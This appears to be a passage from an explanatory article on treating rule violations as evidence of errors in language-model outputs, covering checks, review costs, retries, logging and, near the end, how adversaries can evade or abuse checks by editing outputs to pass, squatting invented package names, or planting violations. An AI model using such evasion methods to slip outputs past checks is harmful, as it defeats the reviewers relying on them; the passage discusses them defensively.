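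The checks made no clear difference to the ranking. On Spider, AUROC was 0.749 for agreement alone and 0.725 with the checks. On a repeat of BIRD, it was 0.739 for agreement alone and 0.755 with the checks. Both differences could be due to chance.

Among Spider answers that had passed on agreement, the checks downgraded 157 of 849 correct answers (18%) and 9 of 40 wrong ones (23%), a likelihood ratio of 1.2. On BIRD, they downgraded 218 of 970 correct answers (22%) and 46 of 107 wrong ones (43%), a ratio of 1.9. Venkat and Anjali founded the company that makes the system, so they had no obvious reason to make its checks look weak. They note that checks may do better on messier databases.

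The strict checks caught all 240 errors that the researchers planted in correct answers, 60 of each of four kinds. But the original scoring system, which included those checks, withheld only 44% of the wrong answers that the model produced by itself on BIRD. Real mistakes are often valid queries that answer a different question. In an example from the paper, a query counts the sites in one state and returns 2. The right number is 213, but the query misses most of the sites because staff had stopped filling in the location column years earlier.

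Combining token probabilities with the results of running a query can make a larger difference. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) tested a score that averages the probabilities of the tokens that matter, such as table names, and ignores optional ones. For GPT-3.5 on BIRD, feedback from running the query raised the score's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.79. The gain was less than 0.01 on the simpler Spider questions, and also for a score that already compared the results of several queries. Some of the gain on BIRD may simply reflect the fact that a query that cannot run is always wrong.

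Jin and colleagues combined many signals to predict which fields a model had read correctly. They checked formats and arithmetic (net amount plus tax must equal the total), and whether a value was legible, sat in its usual place on the page, and matched a second model's reading. The combined signals reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for the models' stated confidence and self-agreement. Most of the improvement came from legibility and position. They write that the format and arithmetic rules "add little marginal signal", because the wrong values were well formed and none of the fields had a checksum. Rules might help more with bank account numbers, where a checksum exposes most mistyped digits.

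### When a review is worth its cost

The example of 1,000 answers shows how much a check can save. Suppose every review costs the same and finds every error, and a program repairs the violations themselves for free. The check flags 28 answers, of which 20 have residual errors, so reviewing them is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than 28/20 = 1.4 reviews. Of the other 972 answers, 180 have residual errors, so reviewing them is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than 972/180 = 5.4 reviews. Without the check, the choice would be to review everything or nothing, and reviewing everything is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than 1,000/200 = 5 reviews.

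| Cost of a missed error, in reviews | Best choice without the check | Best choice with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Review nothing | Review nothing |
| 1.4 to 5 | Review nothing | Review the 28 flagged answers |
| 5 to 5.4 | Review everything | Review the 28 flagged answers |
| Above 5.4 | Review everything | Review everything |

The check therefore changes the decision only when a missed error is as bad as 1.4 to 5.4 extra reviews. It saves the most when a missed error is as bad as 5. Reviewing everything then takes 1,000 reviews, and reviewing nothing lets through errors as bad as 1,000 reviews. Reviewing only the answers that fail the check means 28 reviews and 180 missed errors, for a total of 28 + 180 × 5 = 928, a saving of about 7%. If an error could put a patient on the wrong drug, someone should review every answer, including those that pass.

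If violations were purely local slips, flagged answers would have residual errors 20% of the time, like all the others. Both thresholds would be 5, and the check would never change the decision. Imperfect reviewers raise the thresholds. If they find only half of the errors, the original thresholds double, from 1.4 to 2.8 and from 5.4 to 10.8.

Agreement between generated answers is useful over a wider range of error severity. In the Spider results, reviewing the 94 answers with low agreement is worthwhile if missing an error is more than 2.8 times as bad as having to do one review. For the other 889 answers, the threshold is about 22 times. These figures leave out the resources needed to generate four extra answers to every question.

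### Repair, retry or ask someone

The best response to a violation depends on its cause.

| Response | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Repair the output | A local slip, because the rest of the output is probably as good as usual |
| Retry | A local slip, because a new sample is unlikely to repeat it |
| Discard the output | A poor sample, when there are others to choose from |
| Send it to a person | A shared cause in the input, such as a hard question or an illegible page |
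| Distrust the whole batch | A shared cause in the model, the prompt or the software |

Many systems retry automatically and add the error message to the prompt. The message identifies the broken rule but usually adds nothing about the question. If the model misunderstood the question, the next answer will probably have the same fault, and the system will accept it once it is valid. In Wu and Xiao's test, taking the majority of ten answers corrected only 38% of the model's initial errors. Adding the document's definition of a term to the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 97%, while adding the model's own explanation raised it only to 71%. A retry can therefore work even when the model misunderstood the question, but only if someone supplies the missing information.

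Repeating the prompt can also help identify the cause. A violation that appears in one sample out of ten is more likely to be a slip. If it appears in all ten, as some invented package names did, the next step is to repair one output and test whether anything else is wrong.

Repairs can spoil correct answers. On 65 arithmetic problems with planted errors, Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5 3B redo an earlier step when a detector based on the model's internal activity signaled a problem. This corrected 21 final answers but spoiled 16 that would have been right. Telling the model to recheck its work corrected none and spoiled none. Generating four versions of the next step and using the detector to choose one corrected four and spoiled one. Repairs triggered by a validity check, rather than by this detector, carry the same risk of rewriting something correct.

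A person can help most when the input is the problem, because they can look at the original page or ask what the user meant. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) argues that most errors in reading documents come from the document. When a page is illegible, a model can give high token probabilities to text it has copied from noise, so those probabilities will not reveal the mistake.

Rule violations can be one of several signals used to decide which outputs people review. *FinixDoc* (2026) describes a system for labelling financial documents that combines the number of rule violations with other signals, including agreement between models. The system then accepts each page, adds it to a pool from which people check a sample, or sends it for compulsory review.

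Discarding invalid outputs works well for a chemist with thousands of candidate molecules. It is riskier when every input needs an answer, because the discarded outputs may come mostly from the hardest inputs. Rejecting a whole batch makes sense if the cause affects all of it, such as a fault that cut off the end of every prompt. A sudden rise in the failure rate is better evidence of such a fault than a single violation is.

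### Keeping a record of the first failure

However it handles a failure, the system should save the original output before changing it. If a program silently repairs the 28 flagged answers, all 1,000 will pass the check. Someone who sees only the final versions would estimate a 20% chance of a remaining error in each, although the chance is still 71% for the 28 repaired answers.

Logging only the final outputs can also hide much of the difference in how many attempts models need. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026), nine models answered questions by filling in JSON templates, with up to three retries per template. Every question required three templates, so a model that never failed would need three attempts per question. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

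The first error message may also cover only part of the problem. The most common failure in Verma's data, with 681 cases, was JSON wrapped in code-block markers. Removing the markers made only 48% of these outputs valid. The rest had other violations that were missing from the original message, mostly fields that were too long. A useful log would therefore keep the raw output and add each new violation found after a repair.

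Without that record, engineers can misjudge a change to a prompt. When some of Verma's prompts discouraged the markers, failures seemed to shift to excessive length. The fields had probably been too long before, but the checker had stopped when it found a marker.

### Deliberate evasion

The evidence for using violations as warnings comes mostly from unintended mistakes. Someone who wants to deceive a user can learn the rules, run the same check, and edit the output until it passes, which takes little effort because checks are fast. If the check is a lookup, an attacker can also make a false item pass, for example by registering a package name that models tend to invent.

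There seem to be no published measurements of how often people do this, but the example of 1,000 answers shows how it would affect the evidence. With ordinary mistakes, a pass lowers the chance of a residual error from 20% to 18.5%. Suppose instead that an adversary wrote the 200 bad answers so that they all pass, while 8 of the 800 good answers fail because of slips. A pass then raises the chance of an error slightly, to 200/992, or 20.2%, and the only answers that fail are good ones.

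A stricter validator can still enforce the rules it covers. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stacks blocks according to plans from GPT-4. A separate program approves a plan only if it follows the rules and reaches the goal, so the robot never carries out an invalid plan, however often GPT-4 proposes one. Even an adversary could not get an invalid plan approved unless the validator had a flaw. But a valid plan could still do damage that the rules don't cover. Safety filters that act while a plan is running have a similar limit, because they block only the violations that their model of the system can predict.

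Defending against outputs crafted by an adversary therefore requires controls that limit the harm they can do, such as running unknown code where it cannot reach private files. Keeping some checks secret can help, but only until the adversary learns them or finds a way to test guesses against them.

An adversary could also plant violations. If a company rejects a whole batch after one failure, someone who can alter a single output could get hundreds of good ones thrown away by adding one impossible word to it.
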